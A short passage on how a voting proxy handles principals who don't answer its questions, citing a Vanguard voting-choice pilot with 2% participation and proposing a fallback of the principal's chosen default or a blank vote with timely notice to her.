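Many principals won't answer their proxy's questions, however few it asks. When Vanguard, a large asset manager, tested a scheme that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. People who set up a proxy have shown more interest than investors who were merely eligible for a scheme, but some will still ignore its messages in a busy week, so the proxy needs a rule for when they don't reply. It can use whatever fallback its principal chose at the start. If she never chose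 one, the proxy should check how the election counts blanks, then leave the measure blank and tell her in time to vote herself.
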